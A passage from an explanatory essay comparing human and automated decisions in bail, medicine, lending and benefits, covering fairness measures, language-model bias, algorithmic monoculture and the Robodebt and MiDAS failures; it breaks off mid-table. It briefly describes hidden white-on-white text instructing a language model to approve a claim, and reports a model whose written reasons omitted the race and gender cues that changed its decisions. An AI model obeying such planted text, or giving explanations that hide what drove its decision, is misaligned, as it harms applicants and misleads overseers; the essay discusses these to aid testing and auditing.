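By jailing those extra defendants, the second group of judges cut missed court dates by 9.9%. Jailing the same number in the order the model ranked them would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%. Using the model's ranking, the judges could also have achieved the same 9.9% cut by jailing an extra 2.8% of defendants instead of 6.6%. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released, because it starts with people whom lenient judges released and only varies which of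 them are detained.

The comparison assumes that lenient judges are no better than stricter ones at spotting dangerous people from unrecorded clues. The team tested this by training a model on defendants released by the lenient judges, then using it to predict outcomes for people released by stricter judges. The predictions matched the actual outcomes well, which would be surprising if the lenient judges were better at reading such clues.

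The larger figures, a 24.7% cut in missed court dates or a 41.9% cut in jailing, come from a broader simulation in which the model decides every case. The model would release some people whom judges jailed, so the team estimated their outcomes from those of similar defendants who were released. Under the assumption least favourable to the model, that everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court, the gains shrank to about 14% fewer missed court dates or 19% less jailing.

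### Whether the gains survive other aims

Judges may have been trying to prevent something other than missed court dates, but ranking defendants only by that risk would also have reduced rearrests by 11.1% and rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. A model trained to predict those three crimes would have cut them by 57.3% without jailing more people. The team also required the model to jail no more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, and almost all of the gain remained.

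The data did not record some aims judges may have had, such as letting a defendant keep his job or look after his children. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which judges who received guidelines based on predicted risk moved their decisions towards them. The team took this as a sign that the judges had not already been doing the best they could by their own standards. This evidence is weak, because people may follow official guidelines simply because they are official. If New York's judges gave weight to jobs and families, some of their apparent errors were deliberate choices.

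Noise probably explains part of the rest. The team trained another model to predict the judges' decisions, using no information about outcomes, and then let this "predicted judge" decide. It had to jail an extra 4.7% of defendants to get the same result that the second group of real judges got by jailing an extra 6.6%. Whatever led judges to depart from their usual practice in a particular case, whether their mood or the defendant's appearance, made their decisions worse on average.

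A logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted facts, also beat the judges. The machine-learning model's gain was 25% larger, so the simpler formula would have delivered about four-fifths of that gain. Getting the remaining fifth requires a model that is much harder to follow.

The advantage also appeared beyond New York. In records of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large American counties, the simulated gains were either 18.8% less crime or 24.5% less jailing, with crime this time including rearrests as well as missed hearings.

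Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, analysed the same New York decisions with a different method and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* took this to mean that algorithms would be 20% more accurate, but the figure is a share of judges, not a rate of error. It also doesn't show how well the remaining judges predict misconduct. A later report on the city's courts, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), calls such predictions "enormously difficult for all people", including experienced judges.

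### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to machines. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests. At each hearing the judge chose between cash bail, which requires a deposit before release, and a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return. If the case number was even, as in about half the cases, the judge also received the Public Safety Assessment, the points-based score described earlier, with a recommendation for one or the other (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). Prosecutors couldn't influence the numbering, so the two groups were alike.

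The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, but the team could still say something about that option. The 943 hearings without the score fall into four categories.

| Hearings without the score | Score recommended signature bond | Score recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge set signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge set cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The judge and the score agreed in 659 cases, so they made the same errors in those cases. In 195 cases the judge was more lenient than the score recommended, and the records show how those defendants behaved. Nobody knows how the other 89 defendants, whom the judge treated more harshly than the score recommended, would have behaved on a signature bond. The team therefore calculated the result under the most and least favourable assumptions about these 89, and used the other half of the trial to narrow the range.

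When the judge was given the score, agreement with the recommendations rose from 70% to 75.5%, but the judge's error rate did not change significantly. Relying on the score alone would have meant cash bail for more people who didn't need it. For new violent crime, the score's overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's. The score showed no significant advantage in identifying people who went on to offend.

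### Why New York and Wisconsin differ

Much of the difference may come from strictness. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the model with judges while holding the number of people in jail fixed. In Dane County, the score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in 25%, so that comparison reflected both how well each ranked defendants and where each set the threshold for bail.

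When violent crime is rare and all errors count equally, a decider that sets cash bail less often can make fewer errors than a stricter one, however badly it ranks people by risk. Suppose 5 of 100 defendants would commit a violent crime if released on a signature bond. A decider that ranks them perfectly and puts 36 on cash bail includes all five, but the other 31 are errors. A judge who ranks them as badly as possible and puts 25 on cash bail makes 30 errors, because all 25 demands are unnecessary and all five dangerous defendants are missed.

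Ben-Michael and colleagues varied how much an unnecessary bail counted relative to a missed offender, from one-hundredth as much to one hundred times as much. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better than the score alone when this ratio was at least 0.35. For missed court dates, the ratio had to be at least 1.63. The score alone was not clearly better at any ratio they tried. The evidence was inconclusive at low ratios, where a strict decider should do well, so strictness may not fully explain the results. But the trial doesn't show that judges rank defendants better than the score does.

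The two machines also had little in common apart from their purpose. The Wisconsin score adds up points for nine factors, mostly from the criminal record, while the New York model had learned local patterns from hundreds of thousands of cases. The Wisconsin judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family, none of which went into the score. The score is also transparent, so its worse performance against the judge is weak evidence about what an opaque model could do.

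Each study partly makes up for the other's limitations. The New York study covered far more cases and many judges, but it simulated the machine's decisions. The Wisconsin study, published by Ben-Michael and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, randomised who saw the score, but it covered a single county and used interim data from about 40% of the cases enrolled. A court could not rely on either result for its own model without testing that model at the release rate it intended to use.

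### Heart attacks and car loans

Hospitals face selective labels too. Emergency doctors decide which patients to test for a blocked heart artery, and untested patients have no test result. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model to estimate each patient's risk and looked for cases where its estimates conflicted with the doctors' decisions. For untested patients, they used later outcomes, including heart attacks and deaths, as evidence.

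Doctors made errors in both directions. They tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from it, and they failed to test some whose risk was predictably high and who then fell seriously ill or died. Comparing shifts that received similar patients but tested them at different rates supported the same conclusion. Doctors also seemed to give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain.

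This pattern is hard to explain by how readily doctors order tests. A cautious hospital would test too many people, and one short of money would test too few. The presence of both errors suggests that doctors misjudged which patients most needed testing. The study used real patients and outcomes, but the model never ordered a test.

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a car lender that randomly assigned loan applications to be decided by human or automated underwriting. Loans the machine underwrote earned 10.2% more profit each, and the advantage was greater for riskier and more complex loans. Random assignment made the two groups of applications alike, so the lender could compare the overall results of each process without guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid.

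Of the designs so far, this one comes closest to directly testing AI that decides alone, with real applications, working underwriters and money at stake. However, it measured success by the lender's profit per loan, which can rise even when borrowers are wrongly turned down or pay too much interest. Borrowers might care more about those errors. A public office that copied the design would need to count its own wrongful refusals and wrongful grants instead of measuring profit.

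### Language models against professionals

The Wisconsin study also includes a rare test of a language model on real decisions and their outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the facts behind each defendant's score and told it to decide as a Dane County judge would. It had to answer 0 for release or 1 for cash bail and then explain its decision in detail. With their settings, it always gave the same answer to the same prompt.

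Llama 3 imposed unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judge did, for men and women and for white and non-white defendants, and it made more errors overall. Its decisions were free of noise and each came with a written reason, but that didn't make them accurate. Its instructions were to impose bail if the risks were "too high", without defining that, so strictness may again account for part of the result. Llama 3 is also an old model by now, and a newer one might use the same facts better, but it still wouldn't have the police officer's statement unless someone supplied it.

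Some comparisons in medicine have been more favorable to AI. In the 2025 version of *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced doctors on the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. Given only the information available on arrival, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, against 55% and 50% for the two doctors. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The patients were real, but o1 and the doctors worked from text, so the doctors couldn't examine anyone. The study did not measure whether more accurate diagnoses led to better outcomes for patients.

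*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found a much larger gap. The best version of its system, which coordinates several queries to a language model, diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%. However, the doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or the internet. Journals publish such cases because they are unusual, so the result is weak evidence of how the system and doctors would compare on a normal day at a clinic.

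| Comparison | Cases | Standard of success | People on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 on bail, Ben-Michael and colleagues | Real | Defendants' behaviour, with a range where it was unknown | The judge who decided the cases |
| Emergency diagnosis, Brodeur and colleagues | Real | Diagnosis, as graded by other doctors | Two doctors reading the records |
| Difficult diagnoses, Nori and colleagues | Real but unusual | Published diagnosis | 21 doctors without their usual aids |
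| Choice of law, Posner and Saran | Invented | The legally correct answer | 61 federal judges with 50 minutes |

The language model lost only one comparison in the table, and it was the only one against the person who actually made the decision. Four studies are too few to establish a pattern, especially when their tasks differ and their models are years apart. Still, a buyer who hears that a model "beats doctors" should ask whether the doctors were working as they normally do.

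### A checklist for a fair comparison

The invented benefits office could carry out its own comparison on 1,000 past applications, with these rules.

- Use the same cases for both sides. Draw them at random from applications that arrived after the machine's training data ends, and include the refused ones.
- Give the machine only what was in the file on the day of the decision. If officers also telephoned applicants, record what they learned, or accept that the test compares two processes with different information.
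- Establish the true answer independently. Specialists should recheck every file without seeing what the officer or the machine decided.
- Use the decisions that the office's own officers made in ordinary working conditions, including the rushed ones. A panel of its best staff with an hour per file would be a fairer picture of an office that doesn't exist.
- Compare at the same strictness as well as at the proposed threshold. If the machine would approve more people, find out how the officers would do if they approved that many too.

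The office should also check whether 1,000 files are enough. At the error rates used earlier, it would expect 130 errors from the officers and 126 from the machine. If both sides got the same 50 files wrong, the officers alone would be wrong on 80 and the machine alone on 76. Chance could easily shift this gap by 12 or more in either direction (the square root of 80 + 76 is about 12.5), so a gap of 4 would not show which side makes fewer errors.

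Wrongful refusals would be easier to judge. The office would expect 60 from the officers and 42 from the machine. If both wrongly refused the same 25 people, another 35 would be wrongly refused only by the officers and 17 only by the machine. That gap of 18 is about two and a half times the typical effect of chance, which is the square root of 52 (35 plus 17), or roughly 7. This sample would give the office reasonable evidence that the machine wrongly refuses fewer people, but none that it makes fewer errors in total.

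## Finding the failures that an average error rate hides

### A better average and a worse result for some

In the invented benefits example, the machine wrongly refuses 420 eligible people a year and the officers wrongly refuse 600. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 eligible applicants have irregular work histories, such as seasonal jobs or several employers in one month.

| Eligible applicants in the invented office | Officers wrongly refuse | Machine wrongly refuses |
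|---|---|---|
| 300 with irregular work histories | 60 (20%) | 150 (50%) |
| 2,700 others | 540 (20%) | 270 (10%) |
| All 3,000 | 600 (20%) | 420 (14%) |

The machine halves wrongful refusals in the large group, but its error rate in the small group is two and a half times the officers'. The large group's gain hides this in the average. Someone in the small group, such as a person who cleans hotels in summer and picks fruit in autumn, would be better off with an officer. Weighting wrongful refusals more heavily does not reveal the problem, because the weight is the same whoever is refused.

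A random sample may not expose it either. A test on 1,000 past files would include only about 30 eligible people with irregular histories. The machine would refuse about 15 of them and the officers about 6, which is enough to raise a suspicion. For a group one-tenth the size, the sample would contain three people, too few to learn anything from. The office should draw extra files from every group it has reason to worry about and report their results separately.

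The office may not know which groups to worry about. Comparing men with women, or young with old, could miss a problem with seasonal workers. Specialists can also collect the files that the machine got wrong and the officers got right, then look for what those files share. They need to check any pattern on files that weren't used to find it, since a set of errors will usually have something in common by chance.

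### How bias enters a system that is never told the group

A machine can treat a group differently without being told who belongs to it, because other facts in the file can lead it to do so, as they do for seasonal workers. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, explain how this happens with race and bail. If police and prosecutors have treated Black people more harshly, Black defendants will have more convictions on record than white defendants who are equally likely to miss court or be rearrested. A score that adds points for convictions will then rate the Black defendants as riskier.

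They define algorithmic discrimination as a difference in scores between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. For a score that adds up weighted facts, it has a simple formula:

discrimination = (gap in fact 1 × weight of fact 1) + (gap in fact 2 × weight of fact 2) + …

Each gap is the difference in that fact between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. In an invented example, 40% of these Black defendants and 30% of these white defendants have a prior conviction, and a conviction adds 10 percentage points to predicted risk. Multiplying the gap of 0.10 by the weight of 0.10 shows that prior convictions raise the average Black defendant's score by one percentage point relative to the average white defendant's. In New York, nearly all of the 12 facts the team examined raised Black defendants' scores relative to white defendants'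 scores.

Measuring the gaps requires knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which no record shows. An earlier paper by the same team, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021), addresses this with a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge who releases everyone. Because New York assigns judges more or less at random, the misconduct rate among her defendants would match the rate for all defendants. Some real judges release 85% or more of their defendants. The team plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. It did this separately for Black and white defendants, using 595,186 cases and 268 judges.

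The 2021 paper tested a model of the same type as the one in the New York bail study, again without giving it defendants' race. When set to release 73% of defendants, as the city's judges did, the model recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The raw gap in its recommendations was 10.4 points, so differences in potential for misconduct explained only about a quarter of it. A simpler formula produced a gap of 6.7 points, which suggests that choosing a model people can follow would not have been enough to solve the problem.

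To remove the discrimination, the 2024 paper subtracts each gap from the corresponding fact before building the score. In the invented example, 0.10 comes off every Black defendant's conviction entry, so that the entries no longer differ on average between Black and white defendants who would behave alike. An ordinary score rated Black defendants 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, riskier than comparable white defendants. The corrected score removed that difference and had a 12.1% lower mean squared error.

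Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", but the gain in accuracy came from a separate step. Correcting for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants cut the error by about 12.5%, and removing the discrimination then raised it slightly. The legal problem could be larger, because the adjustment for discrimination uses race explicitly. An American court might object to that, but an unadjusted score might break the law by treating equally risky people differently.

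The method also measures misconduct partly by arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, a Black defendant and a white defendant with the same chance of rearrest have not behaved the same way. The correction does not remove that bias. The invented benefits office can avoid this problem by comparing refusals among people its specialists have found eligible.

### Why the common measures of fairness conflict

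Even with perfect records, people can disagree about whether a system is fair. Suppose a machine estimates that each applicant in two groups of 100 has either an 80% or a 20% chance of being eligible.

| Invented applicants | Estimate of 80% | Estimate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: 50 of 100 eligible | 50 people, 40 eligible | 50 people, 10 eligible |
| Group B: 32 of 100 eligible | 20 people, 16 eligible | 80 people, 16 eligible |

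The estimates are calibrated in both groups, meaning that 80% of the people with an estimate of 80% are eligible, as are 20% of those with an estimate of 20%. If the office grants only the applications with the higher estimate, it wrongly refuses 10 of the 50 eligible people in group A (20%) and 16 of the 32 in group B (50%). It also wrongly grants 20% of the ineligible applications in group A but only 6% in group B. Eligible people in group B are therefore more likely to be refused, even though the estimates mean the same thing in both groups.

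In the argument over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, critics showed that its errors fell more heavily on Black defendants, while defenders showed that its estimates were equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the tool could not satisfy both sides. Applied to decisions about eligibility, their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for eligible people in both groups, and the same average score for ineligible people in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have the same base rate (the share of people who are eligible) or the system never makes a mistake.

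A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its eligible members and y the average score of its ineligible members. If the scores are calibrated, the average score for the whole group must equal p:

px + (1 − p)y = p, or (1 − p)y = p(1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p is different, the second equation can hold for both values of p only if y is 0 and x is 1, so that every ineligible person scores 0% and every eligible person 100%. The conflict remains even if the conditions only have to hold approximately, unless the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

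The theorem applies equally to machines and to officers who estimate people's chances, so it is no reason to prefer either. An office still has to choose which measure matters most. When people have a legal right to a benefit, there is a strong case for comparing how many eligible people are refused in each group, because those people lose something they are owed. The office can also reduce the conflict by collecting better information. If the machine is unsure about group B because its members rarely have payslips, asking for bank statements might help more than any adjustment to the scores.

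### Biases that language models do not mention

Language models add a difficulty because their behaviour can change with the wording around a case. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models CVs that differed only in names suggesting a Black or white, male or female candidate. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate almost eliminated any difference in who got an interview.

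They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same instructions against discrimination, differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12%. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2% to 11%. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The bias persisted when the researchers removed the phrases about diversity from one company's description.

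The models could also infer race from a candidate's college, so removing names from applications would not have stopped them from favouring candidates by race. When the researchers added a line to anonymous CVs saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni group, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

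Reading the models' reasons did not help either. The researchers found 63 CVs on which one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned either. (Whether stated reasons match the real process is a larger question, which the next section takes up.)

They had more success by changing the models' internal calculations. They compared the numbers inside a model when it read about candidates from different groups, found the pattern that separated the groups, and moved every candidate's numbers to the midpoint of that pattern. Bias fell below 2.5% in every test, usually with only a small loss on a general knowledge exam. An office needs access to the model's internals to do this, and buyers of commercial models usually lack it.

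A tester has to think of a bias before testing for it, and few would think of every bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates that step. One language model reads a few applications and suggests features that might affect a decision. For each feature, a program then creates pairs of applications that differ only in that feature, and the model being tested decides on both. The researchers flag a feature if it shifts decisions by more than chance would explain and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

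They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The models again tended to favour women and minority applicants, usually by 2 to 6 percentage points. The method also found preferences that a standard audit of race and gender would miss. On loan applications, three models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two favoured a formal tone. A benefits office should take particular note of these language preferences, because its applicants write their own letters and some write poorly.

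When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, their method caught 85% of the planted biases, so a model that passes the test may still be biased. The method can also flag a factor that is a legitimate reason for a decision. Because the changes to an application may carry other signals, such as occupations associated with women, the direction of a bias is less certain than its existence. All seven models date from 2025, and an office using a newer one would have to run the test again with its own instructions and forms.

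### When everyone makes the same mistake

Inconsistent officials at least make different mistakes. Suppose each official has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing an eligible applicant, and their mistakes are unrelated. An eligible applicant who applies to three of them has a 0.8% chance of being refused by all three. If the three offices use the same machine, with the same error rate, on the same file, the chance stays at 20% because the second and third answers repeat the first. Real officials share training, manuals and prejudices, so the true figure for them lies between 0.8% and 20%.

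*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites an experiment in which American employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones, with large differences between employers. An applicant whom one firm treated unfairly could still find fairer treatment at another. That is harder if many firms use the same hiring system, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out.

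Monoculture can also make decisions worse overall. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied a mathematical model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, at some level of accuracy each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

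This happens because the second firm to hire takes the next name from the same list the first firm used. If the list wrongly puts a weak candidate near the top, the second firm can end up hiring that person. With a separate ranking, it would have evaluated the remaining candidates afresh. Sharing an algorithm does not always cause this loss, since a perfect ranking would be best for both firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

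The theorem is about competition for scarce candidates, so it has little bearing on a benefits office, where granting one application does not use up another. In both settings, though, there is a risk that the same person is refused everywhere.

Buying models from different suppliers may offer less protection against shared errors than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one set of questions, pairs agreed about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between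 the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used a mix of language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so the 20% is not a count of mistakes.

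Bone and colleagues tried to separate agreement about qualifications from shared bias. They compared ten models before and after post-training, the training that turns a program for continuing text into an assistant that follows instructions. Each model chose between two candidates for a job. The share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models usually rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3% after post-training. Most of the increase seems to have come from the models giving more weight to skills and experience, which employers would want. But these near-unanimous rejections affected 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. The choices were also based on short, artificial profiles instead of full CVs.

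Monoculture may also help applicants. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, which limited each firm to one hire and each applicant to one job, those who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model. The firms wanted the same people, who therefore had more offers to choose from. Sending many applications also became less of an advantage. When firms chose at random, an applicant who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as one who sent a single application. When all firms used one model, that applicant was only about twice as likely. Neither benefit helps someone whom the shared model wrongly ranks at the bottom.

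Shared errors also make it risky to use one language model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. If the invented office had a second model check the first one's refusals, the two might agree on many of the 150 wrongful refusals of people with irregular work histories. Specialists would need to recheck some of the cases where the models agreed, as well as those where they differed.

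### When the cases change, or applicants adapt

A machine's overall error rate can also rise without any change to its program, because the mix of applicants changes. Suppose a large local employer closes, and the number of people with irregular work histories rises from 300 to 900 of the 3,000 eligible applicants. If the machine still wrongly refuses 50% of them and 10% of the others, its wrongful refusals rise from 420 to 660. The officers, who wrongly refuse 20% of both groups, still make 600, so the machine now makes more wrongful refusals than they do. The two totals are equal when 750 of the applicants have irregular work histories.

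This is a simple case of shift, which means that the cases no longer resemble those the system was built and tested on. It shows up in the applications themselves, so the office can detect it by comparing this month's mix of cases with the mix in the test. Before buying the system, the office can also have the builders build it from older files only and test it on files from the most recent year.

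In another kind of shift, the applications look the same but the right answers change. If a new law raises the income limit, a machine built under the old one will refuse newly eligible people with high confidence. Comparing the mix of cases will not reveal this. The office has to recheck recent decisions against the current law, and it needs monitoring and stopping rules that set out when to act on the results.

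When institutions share a system, shift can affect many of them at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' increasingly similar methods of assessing credit "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed". The tests by Karvonen and Marks show that ordinary use can also involve a shift, since the bias appeared when only the description of the employer changed.

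Applicants may also change what they write to suit the machine. If word gets around that it approves people who describe their job search in a certain way, more letters will describe it that way, whether or not it is true. A trick that works on a fixed machine will keep working, and one person can share it with thousands, whereas a story that deceives one officer may fail with the next. If a language model reads the letters, an applicant could even add text telling it to approve the claim, perhaps in white type on a white page.

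Manipulation mostly produces wrongful grants, and nobody appeals against a grant. An office that measures errors by counting successful appeals will therefore miss them. The warning signs are a phrase that suddenly becomes common, or a rise in approvals that employers' records do not support. To find weaknesses in advance, the office can change only details that an applicant could change freely and see whether the decision changes. This test would have revealed the effect of the single line about an alumni group, and of the formal tone that two models rewarded in loan applications. The office can also pay people to try to fool the system before it goes live and, once it is live, check a random sample of approved claims against independent records.

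### Michigan and Robodebt

The best-known failures of automated benefits decisions had simpler causes. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. It compared the earnings people had reported with those their employers had reported, and in some cases it spread an employer's quarterly figure evenly across the weeks. If the numbers did not match, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. It treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The agency could then demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

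The agency later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that the system had made without any human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. Among cases in which staff had played some part, about 44% were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed, so staff involvement may not account for the whole gap, and a 44% error rate is still indefensible when the findings accuse people of fraud.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, used a similar shortcut. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income in the second half, the scheme would assign her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and she would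 appear to owe money. The method works for people with steady earnings but not for those with irregular work.

Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year. Under Robodebt, the government sent about that many notices in a week and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years before. Tribunal members rejected the averaging in individual cases, but those rulings were not public and the scheme continued. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

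Both schemes failed because officials adopted a bad rule, applied it to huge numbers of people, and gave those people little chance to contest the result. Neither failure came from an opaque learning system. Anyone with access to the averaging rule could have worked through it with a calculator and seen what it would do to a seasonal worker. Requiring the systems to be explainable would therefore not have been enough to prevent either failure. Rechecking a few hundred cases by hand, with irregular earners counted separately, would probably have exposed the problem before the first letters went out.

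## Checking what human and machine explanations are worth

An officer or a language model that refuses an applicant may explain that the applicant's income was too high. Either could be wrong about what caused the refusal, even if the income was too high. One way to check is to change a detail the explanation doesn't mention, such as the tone of the applicant's letter, and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the explanation was at best incomplete. Psychologists were testing people this way decades before anyone tried it on language models.

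### Why people misreport their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone said it hadn't mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

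In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the word pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide. When the researchers suggested that the pairs had influenced them, about a third agreed that they probably had. For some words, though, many more students reported being influenced than could have been.

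Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people do not observe how they reach a judgement. People explain a judgement by picking a cause that seems plausible, so they are right when the real cause is an obvious one. On this account, an officer who says she refused an applicant because his income was over the limit is probably correct. If bad spelling decided a close case, she is unlikely to say so, because it doesn't seem like a reason to refuse someone.

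Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but added that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of a related study found clear evidence that people had some access to their reasons. Identical stockings are also an odd test, because participants had no good reason to prefer one pair. The studies show that people can sincerely give wrong reasons, but they don't measure how often judges or officers do so.

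A later experiment made it possible to detect when an individual gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at once. Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was still no more than 26%.

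People explained their choice with as much detail, confidence and emotion after a swap as they did without one. Some mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had, so it cannot have been the reason for their choice. But a few gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as praising a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn.

One objection is that participants noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled this out, but this assumes that people report accurately on their own minds. The same team later swapped samples of jam and tea, and tasters noticed no more than a third of the swaps. A larger doubt is whether these findings apply to professional decisions. Preferring a face has no consequences and no right answer,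 whereas an officer has a file and a rule to consult. She can easily check that an income was over the limit, but she has nothing to check if her reason was that the applicant seemed evasive.

### The feeling of understanding a person

People also overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked online participants to rate, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm made a certain decision. Half had to explain the process in detail first.

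| Average rating of understanding | Person | Algorithm | Person, after trying to explain | Algorithm, after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist reading scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain the process lowered people's confidence in both cases, but much more when the decider was human. Most of the gap between judge and algorithm disappeared, though people remained 0.8 points more confident about recruiters than about the algorithm. Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that the judge does the same. When the team told participants that ordinary people find it very difficult to assess a defendant's risk, their confidence about the judge fell by only 0.48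 points, instead of 1.38. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found a similar illusion about doctors.

These ratings measure a feeling of understanding, so they do not show that judges are as opaque as algorithms. But they undermine a common argument for keeping a human decider, that people at least know how she thinks. Some philosophers go further. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, for example, argues that because human decision-making is also opaque, critics hold machines to too high a standard, but that is a moral claim about what people are owed.

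### How software explains a score

A scoring model outputs a score without reasons, so its users often run a second program to generate them. The two best-known methods, SHAP and LIME, vary the facts in a file, record how the model's output changes, and estimate how much each fact contributed to that output.

Suppose the invented benefits office has a machine that estimates the chance that an applicant is ineligible and refuses anyone whose estimate is above 50%. One applicant earns $2,400 a month, has two payslips missing and gets an estimate of 80%. A typical applicant earns $1,400 a month, has no payslips missing and gets 20%.

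| Invented estimates of ineligibility | No payslips missing | Two payslips missing |
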